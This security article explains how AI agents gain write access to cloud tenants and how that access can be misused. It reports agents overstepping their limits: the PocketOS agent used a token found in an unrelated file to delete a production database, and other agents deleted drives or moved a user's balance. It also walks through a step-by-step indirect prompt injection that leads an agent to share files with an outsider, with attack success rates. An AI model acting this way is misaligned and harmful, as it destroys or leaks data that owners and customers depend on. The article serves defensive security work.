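# Securing a cloud tenant when AI agents can create, change and share content through APIs

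## How an agent gets permission to write in a cloud tenant

A cloud tenant is one organisation's separate area on a shared cloud platform such as Microsoft 365, Google Workspace or Salesforce. Each tenant has its own users, data and settings, and people in one tenant cannot see into another unless someone gives them access. Employees mostly work in their tenant on screen, while software uses an application programming interface (API), a published list of requests that the platform accepts from programs. The API has a request for almost everything an employee can do on screen. A program makes an API call when it sends one of these requests, for example to upload a file, change a spreadsheet cell or invite someone outside the company to read a folder.

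Organisations now let AI agents call the APIs of their cloud tenants. An agent is software in which a language model chooses and makes calls to tools or APIs to reach a goal. If somebody asks for the month's client reports, the agent works out which files to read, what to write and in which order. An agent that only searches and summarises needs only permission to read. An agent that completes the whole job itself needs write access, which is permission to create, change, delete or share content, or to change who can access it. People grant that permission, sometimes with a single click, and the platform then applies it to every call until somebody revokes it.

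### An invented firm

Suppose an ordinary firm with 300 staff keeps its work in Microsoft 365 (Google Workspace and Salesforce have similar parts under other names). Its tenant has 200,000 files and 40 sites, which are shared spaces where teams or projects keep their documents. The firm runs 50 agents.

In a normal month, the reporting agent, one of the 50, reads a project site of 5,000 files, which is 2.5 per cent of the firm's files. It creates a report for each of 12 clients and shares it by invitation with one contact at that client. It also edits a tracker spreadsheet on the same site.

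### From the model's choice to a changed file

A language model produces text, so it cannot open or save anything by itself. Developers therefore give it tools. A tool is a function in ordinary code, with a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments it takes. The model receives the descriptions along with its task, and can include a tool's name and values for its arguments in its output. The program that called the model then runs the function.

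Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an agent with an outside system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, replaces those connectors with a common one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Its creators compare it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same type of plug.

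Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers tools for a system, and a client runs inside the agent. The client asks the server which tools it has and passes the list to the model. When the model picks one, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The MCP documentation calls this "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke tools based on the context and the user's prompt, without a person naming the tool. In the current version, released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), no session links one request to the next. The tool's name also appears in a request header, where a gateway between the client and server can read it without opening the body.

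Microsoft has a preview version of such a server for SharePoint, the part of Microsoft 365 that holds sites and their documents. Microsoft's *Work IQ SharePoint reference (preview)* lists 35 tools, and the reporting agent could do most of its writing with two of them. `createSmallTextFile` creates a text file of under 5 MB in a document library. `shareFileOrFolder` takes a list of email addresses and a role, "read" or "write", and sends the invitations. None of the 35 tools edits a spreadsheet cell, so the firm's developers would have to write a small tool for the tracker or find another server that has one.

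Take the September report for the seventh client, and suppose it is a plain text file. The model picks `createSmallTextFile` and supplies the arguments, and the client sends a request which, shortened, looks like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "createSmallTextFile",
   "arguments": {
     "filename": "client-07-september.txt",
     "contentText": "Work completed in September: ...",
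     "documentLibraryId": "..."}}}
```

Nothing in the tenant has changed yet. The code behind the tool still has to call the platform's own API, which for Microsoft 365 is Microsoft Graph, a protected gateway to the data in Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's *Files & SharePoint Graph API* (2026), a set of working notes from a project to give an agent the same powers over documents as a human user, gives the form of an upload. Filled in for the seventh client, it is:

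```
PUT https://graph.microsoft.com/v1.0/drives/{library}/items/{folder}:/client-07-september.txt:/content
Authorization: Bearer {access token}

Work completed in September: ...
```

The first line contains the action and the location, and the last line is the content of the new file. Between them is the access token, a string of characters issued earlier by Microsoft's identity service, which shows that the caller has authority to make the request. "Bearer" means the platform accepts the token from anyone who presents it. The tool's code can attach the token, so the model does not need to see it.

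Graph now checks the token. As Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics* explains, a token contains claims, which are details about the application, its permissions and, when it acts on a person's behalf, that person's identity. Graph uses these claims to determine who is calling and whether the caller may perform the operation. If the check succeeds, the platform creates the file. Otherwise, the tool gets an error and the library is unchanged. Graph does not check the reason for the call, so it will accept a report for the wrong client as readily as one for the right client if the token covers both.

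Finally, the platform returns a record of what it did, and the tool passes it to the model. In Microsoft's MCP server for Word, for example, the tool that creates documents returns the file record from Graph. The model can then go on to the next step. To update the tracker, a tool sends Graph a `PATCH` request with new values for a range of cells. To share the report, a tool sends a `POST` request to the report's `invite` address with the client contact's email and the role "read". Each request follows the same sequence and includes the same line containing the token.

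### Who grants the permission

Before an application can get a token, a developer or administrator must register it in the tenant's directory, which Microsoft calls Entra. Registration gives the application an identifier. If the application runs on a server, it also gets a credential, such as a certificate, which it uses to prove its identity when it requests a token. Registration alone does not give the application access to files.

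The access comes from scopes. A scope is a named permission, attached to an access token, that determines which kinds of call the token's holder may make. (Microsoft keeps the word for permissions that an application uses on behalf of a user and calls the others "app roles" or "application permissions"; in looser usage "scope" covers both.)

Consent is a user's or administrator's authorisation for an application to hold the scopes it requests. According to Microsoft, a person signing in to an application for the first time usually sees a prompt that lists the requested permissions and names the publisher. If they accept, the platform records their consent and does not show the prompt again unless the application requests new permissions or someone revokes the grant. Microsoft requires administrator consent for its more powerful permissions. Only an administrator can give this consent, either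 for themselves or for everyone in the organisation.

A scope's reach depends on whose authority the agent uses. With delegated access, the agent acts for a signed-in user and can do only what both its scopes and that user's rights allow. With application access, the agent acts as itself, with no user present, using permissions an administrator granted. Microsoft illustrates the difference with a scope called Files.Read.All. If a project manager at the firm lets an agent use this scope on her behalf, the agent can read any file she can already open, including files shared with her or with a group she belongs to. An agent that has the same scope through application access can read all 200,000 files.

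A third option is an agent account, a user-like account that belongs to the agent and gains access as people share things with it. Microsoft intends it for agents that have to work as a kind of digital employee. It is an optional addition to the agent's ordinary identity, paired one to one with it, for systems that accept only users. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) lists three sign-in procedures for agents in Entra, one for each of these arrangements. The reporting agent could run under any of them, and its tools and API calls would look nearly identical.

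### How to read a permission's name

An administrator reviewing an agent will mostly see a list of permission names such as Files.ReadWrite.All. In Microsoft Graph, these names follow the pattern {resource}.{operation}.{constraint}. The resource is what the permission applies to, such as files, mail, users or groups. The operation is what the holder may do with it. Read allows only reading, while Microsoft defines ReadWrite as reading, creating, updating and deleting, so it includes deletion even though the name doesn't mention it. The constraint sets how far the permission extends. Without a constraint, the permission covers only the signed-in user's own data.

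Microsoft's permissions reference gives these meanings for three of the Files permissions:

| Permission | With delegated access | With application access |
|---|---|---|
| Files.Read | Read the signed-in user's own files | Not available |
| Files.ReadWrite | Read, create, update and delete the signed-in user's own files | Not available |
| Files.ReadWrite.All | Read, create, update and delete every file the user can access | Read, create, update and delete every file in every site |

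The word "All" in a permission name has two meanings. With delegated access it means all the files the signed-in user can reach, which may be a few hundred for a new employee and a large part of the tenant for a managing director. With application access it means every file in the tenant. A reviewer who sees Files.ReadWrite.All on a list therefore has to look up which kind of permission it is to know what it covers. The two shorter forms have no application version, because without a signed-in user there is nobody whose "own files" they could refer to.

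In Microsoft's examples, an application with Files.ReadWrite writes to `/me/drive`, the signed-in user's own OneDrive. An application with Files.ReadWrite.All writes to a file that someone else keeps in their drive and has shared with the user.

The reference also lists whether each permission needs administrator consent. Files.ReadWrite.All needs it for application access, and Microsoft allows only Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators to approve Graph application permissions. For delegated access, the reference lists "No" for all three permissions in the table, which suggests that any employee could approve them.

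That "No" is no longer accurate for many tenants. In June 2025, Microsoft announced a consent policy that it would manage for tenants, as Office 365 for IT Pros reported in *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025). By default, according to Microsoft's notice, users can no longer give third-party applications access to their files and sites and have to ask an administrator to consent for them. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* dates the switch to the middle of August 2025 and lists Files.Read.All among the first four permissions covered. The policy applies only to tenants that use the Microsoft-managed setting, and a tenant with its own consent policy keeps its own rules. An administrator therefore needs to check the tenant's consent settings, as well as the reference, to find out who was able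 to approve an agent's access.

The reporting agent has to write reports, so Files.Read is not enough. Files.ReadWrite is also too narrow, because it covers only a user's own storage, and the tracker and client reports are on a project site. The Microsoft project notes describe the same limit for an agent with its own account, which needs the "All" form to edit a file that somebody else has shared with it. The reporting agent therefore needs Files.ReadWrite.All, unless the firm uses the narrower permissions that Graph also offers for selected sites and files. If the project manager grants Files.ReadWrite.All as delegated access, the agent can write wherever she can. If an administrator grants it as application access, the agent can create, change and delete files on all 40 sites, although it was built to work on only one.

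## Why write access makes an agent a privileged actor

Security teams call an account privileged when it can do things that ordinary accounts can't, such as reset other people's passwords or open everybody's files. Firms try to keep these accounts few and watch them closely. With application access, the reporting agent is privileged too, because it can change or delete every file the firm has, which probably nobody outside the IT department can do. But it is easy to leave off the list of privileged accounts because its job is only to write 12 reports a month.

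### What creating, changing and sharing each do

Creating a file affects the people who later read it, even though it looks like the safest kind of write because it leaves existing content alone. If the reporting agent puts the wrong hours into the seventh client's report, the client has little reason to doubt them, because the report comes from the firm's tenant and has the firm's name on it. The firm can delete the file in seconds, but it can't take back what the client has already read, copied or paid for. A new file can also give the agent influence beyond its permissions. Staff follow written procedures, and other agents search the same sites for material, so a page called "How we approve invoices" may carry authority just because it is in the right folder. On platforms that host infrastructure, an agent may also be able to create servers, which cost money, or credentials, which give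 additional access.

Changing a file affects everyone who relies on it. The firm's staff have used the tracker for months and don't check each cell before acting on it. Suppose another of the 50 agents drafts invoices from the tracker. If the reporting agent marks an unfinished job as complete, the client may get an invoice for it, even though the reporting agent has no access to the invoicing system.

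Platforms usually keep earlier versions of a file, so one bad edit is easy to reverse once somebody notices it. Five thousand bad edits are harder to reverse, because someone has to find the last good version of each file, and colleagues may have made useful changes since. Version history also has a limit, which defaults to 500 versions per file in SharePoint Embedded, a form of SharePoint for developers who build their own applications on it. If the oldest versions are deleted at the limit, an agent stuck in a loop could remove the last good one by saving the same file 500 times. Undoing a deletion depends on the platform keeping deleted data for a while before destroying it.

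Sharing changes who can open content without changing the content itself. It can therefore harm people who never use the file, such as a client whose figures appear in another client's folder. The firm can withdraw access, but it can't retrieve a copy that the recipient has downloaded. A share with the "write" role also lets the recipient change the content. If the recipient is another agent's account, that agent's access grows without an administrator's approval.

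### An employee with the same permission

The project manager may have exactly the same permission as the agent, but it is much less dangerous in her hands. If she needed a minute to open, change and save each file, the 5,000 files on the project site would take her 83 hours, or about two working weeks. She would probably get bored or start to question the job long before she finished. This tedium has protected organisations that gave people more access than they needed. It doesn't stop an agent, which can also work through the night.

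A script can work as fast as an agent, but it makes the changes its author wrote into it, while an agent chooses its API calls by interpreting the task. The text an agent reads as it works, including documents and emails from outside the firm, can also change what it does next.

After an agent deleted a Railway customer's database in April 2026, Abdelwahab, who works for the cloud hosting company, drew a similar distinction between agents and people in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that an agent's actions are less closely tied to what it was asked to do than a person's are, and that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. He gives no measurements, and Railway had an interest in stressing the agent's part in the incident. But CISA (2026), the United States' cybersecurity agency, raised related concerns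 in guidance on AI agents published with partner agencies from five countries, which lists privilege escalation (gaining more access than anyone intended) and gaps in accountability among the new risks.

### How much damage an agent can do before someone stops it

A rough upper bound on the damage needs only three numbers:

```
files damaged ≤ the smaller of:
    writes per second × seconds until someone stops the agent
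    files within the agent's effective reach
```

Effective reach is everything an agent can read, change or share through all its grants, roles and connected systems combined. Suppose the reporting agent makes 5 writes a second, each to a different file. On the 5,000-file site, it can change every file in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. With access to the whole tenant, it can change 18,000 files in the first hour and all 200,000 in about 11 hours, so a fault that began at 8 p.m. could reach every file shortly after 7 a.m.

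Five writes a second is an assumption that needs checking against platform limits. Platforms throttle programs, which means they refuse further requests from a program that sends too many in a given time. For a tenant with up to 1,000 licences, Microsoft allows each application 1,250 "resource units" a minute in SharePoint and suggests an average of 2 units per request, or about 10 requests a second. Applications acting for the same user may together make 3,000 requests in five minutes, which is also 10 a second. An agent that reads each file once and then writes to it once could therefore change 5 files a second under the user limit.

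Google's limits vary much more. The Drive API allows each user 325,000 quota units a minute. An edit or a change of permissions uses 50 units, so a user can make about 108 edits a second, although other checks in Drive may refuse some of them. Google's *Usage limits* for the Docs API allow only one write a second per user. The table shows the shortest time an agent that only writes would need to work through the firm's files at each limit.

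| Route | Writes per second | 5,000 files | 200,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed rate | 5 | 17 minutes | 11 hours |
| SharePoint, one application | About 10 | 8 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Drive API, one user | About 108 | 46 seconds | 31 minutes |
| Drive MCP server, one user | About 17, up to 5,000 calls a day | 5 minutes | 40 days |
| Docs API, one user | 1 | 83 minutes | 2.3 days |

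The assumed rate is about half of SharePoint's limit, far below the Drive API's limit, and above the Docs API's limit for one user. Only the daily cap on Google's Drive MCP server changes the last column much. That cap applies to the free tier, and customers can pay for a higher one. SharePoint also has a daily limit, but changing all 200,000 files would use only a third of it.

A model that chose every edit separately would probably make fewer than 5 writes a second, because it has to generate text for each call. An agent that can run code avoids that delay by writing a loop. Several agents can also work at once. SharePoint's tenant-wide limit allows three applications to run at full speed, and together they could change every file in under two hours. Microsoft and Google set these limits to keep their services reliable for all customers, and an agent doing damage at 5 writes a second in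 SharePoint would stay within them.

The bound also holds only if each write affects one file, which isn't always the case. In Google Sheets, a batch of changes counts as one request towards the usage limits. Sharing has tighter limits than editing. Microsoft allows an application 300 calls in five minutes to certain sharing APIs, and a user 200 external sharing emails an hour. But a single invitation to the folder that holds the project site's documents can give an outsider access to all 5,000 files. For calls like this, an administrator has to multiply the number of calls by the number of files each one affects, so the number of files the agent can reach matters much more than how fast it can make calls.

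### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database with one API call. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept the database on Railway. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

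According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. To do this it needed an API token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services. He says Railway gave no warning that the token also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes.

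Both Crane and Railway have published the command. In the layout of the upload request for the client report, it reads:

```
POST https://backboard.railway.app/graphql/v2
Authorization: Bearer {token}

mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the production database. Crane says that the deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. By his account, the deletion also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and the newest one he could still restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

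Crane also asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply, in which it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as a real confession, since a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The reply is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted. The agent's configuration is more informative. If Crane describes it correctly, the agent had explicit safety rules and made the deletion call anyway.

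Railway's Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token was valid, so the API carried out the request as it would have for any deployment script. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data, but a `volumeDelete` call to the API took effect at once.

Railway already knew about this gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume lost on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

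The two accounts differ on the token. Crane says every Railway token has full authority and the company offers no way to restrict one. Abdelwahab says Railway already had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that Crane's token had the broadest scope, covering his whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to the staging project or environment would have protected the production volume. But Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and the only way Abdelwahab describes to limit access to particular operations is a sign-in method for third-party applications.

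They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they were gone, and Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the API call only made the backups look unavailable on screen. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up their own. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for PocketOS.

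Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete and quotes Crane's message announcing it. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). They were counting from when they got in touch with each other, so that figure excludes most of the time PocketOS was without its data.

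Railway then changed the API so that volumes deleted through it remain recoverable for 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard. It also delays deleting the backups. In *Changelog #0288*, Railway said the change was a response to the agent's deletion of a production database, and promised to make each token's level of access clearer. In September, Railway added commands that restore a database to an earlier moment (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). The restored copy goes in a separate service, so a mistaken restore leaves the original unchanged.

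These changes give a customer two days to notice a deletion. They don't narrow what a token like Crane's can do, and Railway still tells customers that its volume backups don't protect against deletion of the volume. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. His claim that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" there is too strong, because the PocketOS agent sent its request directly to the API with a token it had found on disk. A safer MCP server wouldn't have stopped that request.

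The outcome depended on the agent's effective reach, which included a token nobody had meant to give it. The agent's rate of writes was irrelevant to the damage bound, because one call was enough. An administrator who reviewed only the permissions granted to the agent would have missed the danger.

### How often agents cause damage without an attacker

No outsider tricked the PocketOS agent, and many other agents have also done harm without an attacker. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for Cyera, which sells data security software, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The reports came from incident databases, security news and practitioners' own accounts. Halamish and Tokarev used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them, reviewed the results by hand, and verified 344 cases as relevant to businesses.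 In 188 of these, or 55 per cent, an AI system did damage in a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

Halamish and Tokarev's largest group is deletion, with 65 cases in which an agent destroyed data, code or cloud resources. Nearly all of these involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without a confirmation step. In one, an agent deleted large parts of a Windows drive while its user left it alone for about 40 minutes, which is enough time for about 12,000 writes at 5 writes a second. Outside this group, one user reported that an agent had set up a new Google Cloud project, with billing, that nobody had authorised. Another asked an agent to close a single trading position, and it moved nearly his whole balance to a different account.

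The 55 per cent is a share of the incidents that people reported and Cyera verified. It doesn't give the chance that an agent will cause damage, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to agents having more freedom to act unattended. The rise could also have come from more people using agents or more people reporting problems.

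The category counts are less precise than the headline figure. They add up to 218, 30 more than the 188 cases, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Some incidents may fall into more than one category. Their chart also shows 69 deletions, while their text gives 65. At least one of their examples, an exposure of customer records at Sears, seems to have come from a badly configured database, with no sign that an agent had changed or shared anything.

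The source material also has weaknesses. Cyera drew partly on incident trackers run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is labelled as AI-generated text and reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. Halamish and Tokarev open with the same case and also omit the recovery, although Railway had restored the data a month earlier. Cyera also has a commercial reason to present the problem as large and preventable, because the controls it recommends include the kind of software it sells.

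Even so, the count is good evidence that agents with write access can do serious damage when nobody is attacking them. It is weaker evidence about an agent that writes reports, because most of the severe cases involved coding agents with command-line access. The reporting agent's most likely failure is a wrong figure in the tracker or in a client's report. Cyera's closest category is hidden corruption, in which a system looks normal while its records are wrong. Cyera reports 23 such cases in its text and 29 in its chart, and Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that they have almost certainly undercounted failures that leave no trace.

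## Who could misuse the agent's write access, and how

A threat model lists who could misuse a system, how they would get in and what they could do once inside. For the reporting agent, the list has five entries:

- an outsider who plants instructions in a file the agent reads
- an employee who asks the agent for something they aren't allowed to do themselves
- a thief who steals the agent's token, perhaps from a supplier
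- a malicious application that somebody at the firm approves
- the agent itself, when it makes a mistake or goes beyond its task

The thief and the malicious application don't need the firm's agent to do anything, so a better language model gives no protection against them.

Most of this list also appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. The directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The reporting agent's work on the tracker might meet that standard. Its client reports are harder to judge, because they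 contain confidential figures and leave the firm. Application access to all 40 sites would clearly be too broad.

### Instructions planted in a file

In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. NIST, the US standards institute, also uses the name "agent hijacking". Against the reporting agent, an attack might go like this:

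1. An outsider writes a document that looks ordinary but includes text addressed to an AI agent, perhaps in a place where a human reader won't notice it.
2. The document reaches the firm as an email attachment, and an employee saves it on the project site.
3. During the monthly run, a tool reads the document and passes its text to the model, along with the project manager's request.
4. The model treats the planted text as part of its task and picks the sharing tool, with the site's documents folder and the outsider's address as arguments.
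5. The tool sends the call with the agent's valid token, and the platform issues the invitation.

The attack works at step 4 because the model receives both the request and the document as text. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in documents, but models don't follow this learned tendency every time. The platform doesn't catch the failure at step 5, because the token permits sharing.

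The project manager may not notice, because she still gets her 12 reports. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, worked with government institutes and several AI developers to run a competition on this kind of concealed attack. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted all of them.

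Researchers have also found the weakness in workplace products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let planted instructions extract data without any action by the user. A demonstration by the security company PromptArmor is closer to the reporting agent's situation. According to SuperAlign, a file that looked harmless made Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, send out private data without the user's explicit approval, through an API address the agent was allowed to use.

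Both of these cases involved leaks, but the same method can trigger other kinds of write. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* lists possible results of attacks on agents in Gray Swan's tests, including making directories public, posting passwords on social media and erasing home directories.

A policy check in code outside the model could stop the attack at step 5 by refusing to share anything with addresses other than those of the 12 client contacts. The check wouldn't stop an attacker who is one of those contacts. A client could plant text asking the agent to include a competitor's figures in the client's own report, which the agent would then send to an approved address. To prevent this, the firm could run the agent separately for each client, with access only to that client's files.

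### How often planted instructions work

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares current models from several companies. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best. Attackers compromised them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models came close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own servers, did worst at 94.3 per cent. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings.

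Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on another Gray Swan test. The success rate for prompt injection attacks was 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, compared with 20.0 per cent within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

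In OpenAI's own tests, hidden instructions (indirect attacks) succeeded much more often than instructions typed into a chat (direct attacks). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05 per cent for direct attacks and 3.77 per cent for indirect ones. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross reports 97.13 per cent robustness to indirect attacks, so about 2.9 per cent succeeded.

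How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of agent. VentureBeat compared two of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, both without safeguards. Single attacks succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time against a coding agent, while the rate was 31.5 per cent for a browser agent, which reads and operates web pages. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 reduced the browser figure to 3.7 per cent. With Anthropic's safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

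| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | Up to 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | Up to 15 | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average rate | 2.9% |
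| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, no safeguards | Average rate | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, safeguards on | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The reporting agent reads different content from a browser agent and has different tools, so the firm can't assume any of these rates apply to it. The range still shows why an administrator needs to know which model an agent runs on and whether the agent's supplier can switch models without asking.

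Even a very low rate doesn't make an agent safe, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent, it is 18 per cent. An attacker might need only one file for each attempt against the reporting agent, so 100 planted files among the 5,000 on the project site could lead to 100 attempts in a single monthly run.

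Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, one strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38 per cent after 10 attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6 per cent after 10 and 63 per cent after 100. Some test tasks probably resist nearly every attack, so more attempts at them achieve little.

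Repeated attempts still make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1 per cent. Many tests use automated attacks, but Anthropic says that human researchers consistently find more creative ones. A firm should therefore choose a resistant model, but assume that a planted instruction will sometimes work and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

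### An employee who asks for too much

An employee can misuse the agent by openly asking it for data they can't access themselves. Suppose a junior consultant can't open the folders of clients she doesn't work for. She asks the reporting agent to compare the hours for all 12 clients and save the result in her team's folder. If the agent uses application access, the platform checks the agent's permissions instead of hers, so she gets the file.

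Someone with lower privileges than an agent can get it to act for them. Security specialists call an agent misused this way a confused deputy. An agent that follows planted instructions is also a confused deputy, acting for an outsider who may have no rights in the tenant.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to every part of a company's file systems. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The request sounds like routine maintenance, and deleting the logs removes evidence that investigators might need.

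In tests, people have got agents to break access rules. Nearly 2,000 people took part in a Gray Swan competition in March and April 2025 and made 1.8 million attacks on agents. More than 62,000 of the attacks, about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. The Decoder illustrates one case in which an agent opened another patient's medical record without permission.

The firm can't rely on the model to refuse such requests. In Anthropic's tests of agents that write code or operate a computer, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, even though it resisted prompt injection well. A model also can't identify the consultant's request as improper without information about which folders she may open.

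The platform stores the consultant's access rights, so the firm should have it check them before the agent acts. Delegated access does this if the agent runs under her own sign-in. It doesn't help if everybody's requests run under the project manager's sign-in, because the agent can then use the manager's rights for all of them.

Confused deputies are harder to control when other software also sends them requests. In the agencies' main scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can approve purchases and deal with suppliers. Nobody reviews the permissions after launch, and other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts. Detection takes longer because the logs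 attribute these actions to a trusted agent and so look legitimate.

Checking an employee's rights wouldn't stop this attack, because the request comes from a tool. The organisation would need to treat everything the tool returns as untrusted and limit the payments the agent can approve. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it shows why a tool that seems harmless by itself should get the same review as the agent it is connected to.

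### A stolen token

A thief with a copy of the agent's token can send requests straight to the platform, bypassing the model and any checks inside the agent's own tools. This happened on a large scale in August 2025, when criminals stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft that customers had connected to their Salesforce tenants.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes the theft. From 8 August until at least 18 August, a group that Google calls UNC6395 used Drift's OAuth tokens to enter many companies' Salesforce tenants. (OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application access without sharing their password.) The group first counted the records of customers, sales, users and support cases, then exported large amounts of data. Afterwards it searched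 the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which could have given it access to more systems. It also deleted the jobs that had run its queries, but the logs survived.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known use. A week later, Google found that the group had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesloft had traced the attack to a breach, between March and June, of the GitHub account where it kept software code. The group used tokens stolen from the supplier, so even customers who had configured their own tenants carefully could have lost data.

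Larsen and colleagues describe data theft, with no sign that the group changed customer records. Someone who stole the reporting agent's credential could both steal data and change it. With application access, 12 days would be more than enough to read every file and then change it.

The firm could interrupt this attack by having the platform accept the agent's credential only from network addresses that the agent uses. The addresses that Google linked to the Drift theft include rented cloud servers and exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If Drift's customers had accepted its tokens only from Salesloft's servers, they would probably have blocked calls from those addresses. The restriction fails if the thief works from inside the supplier's network, so the firm also needs short-lived tokens and a fast way to revoke them.

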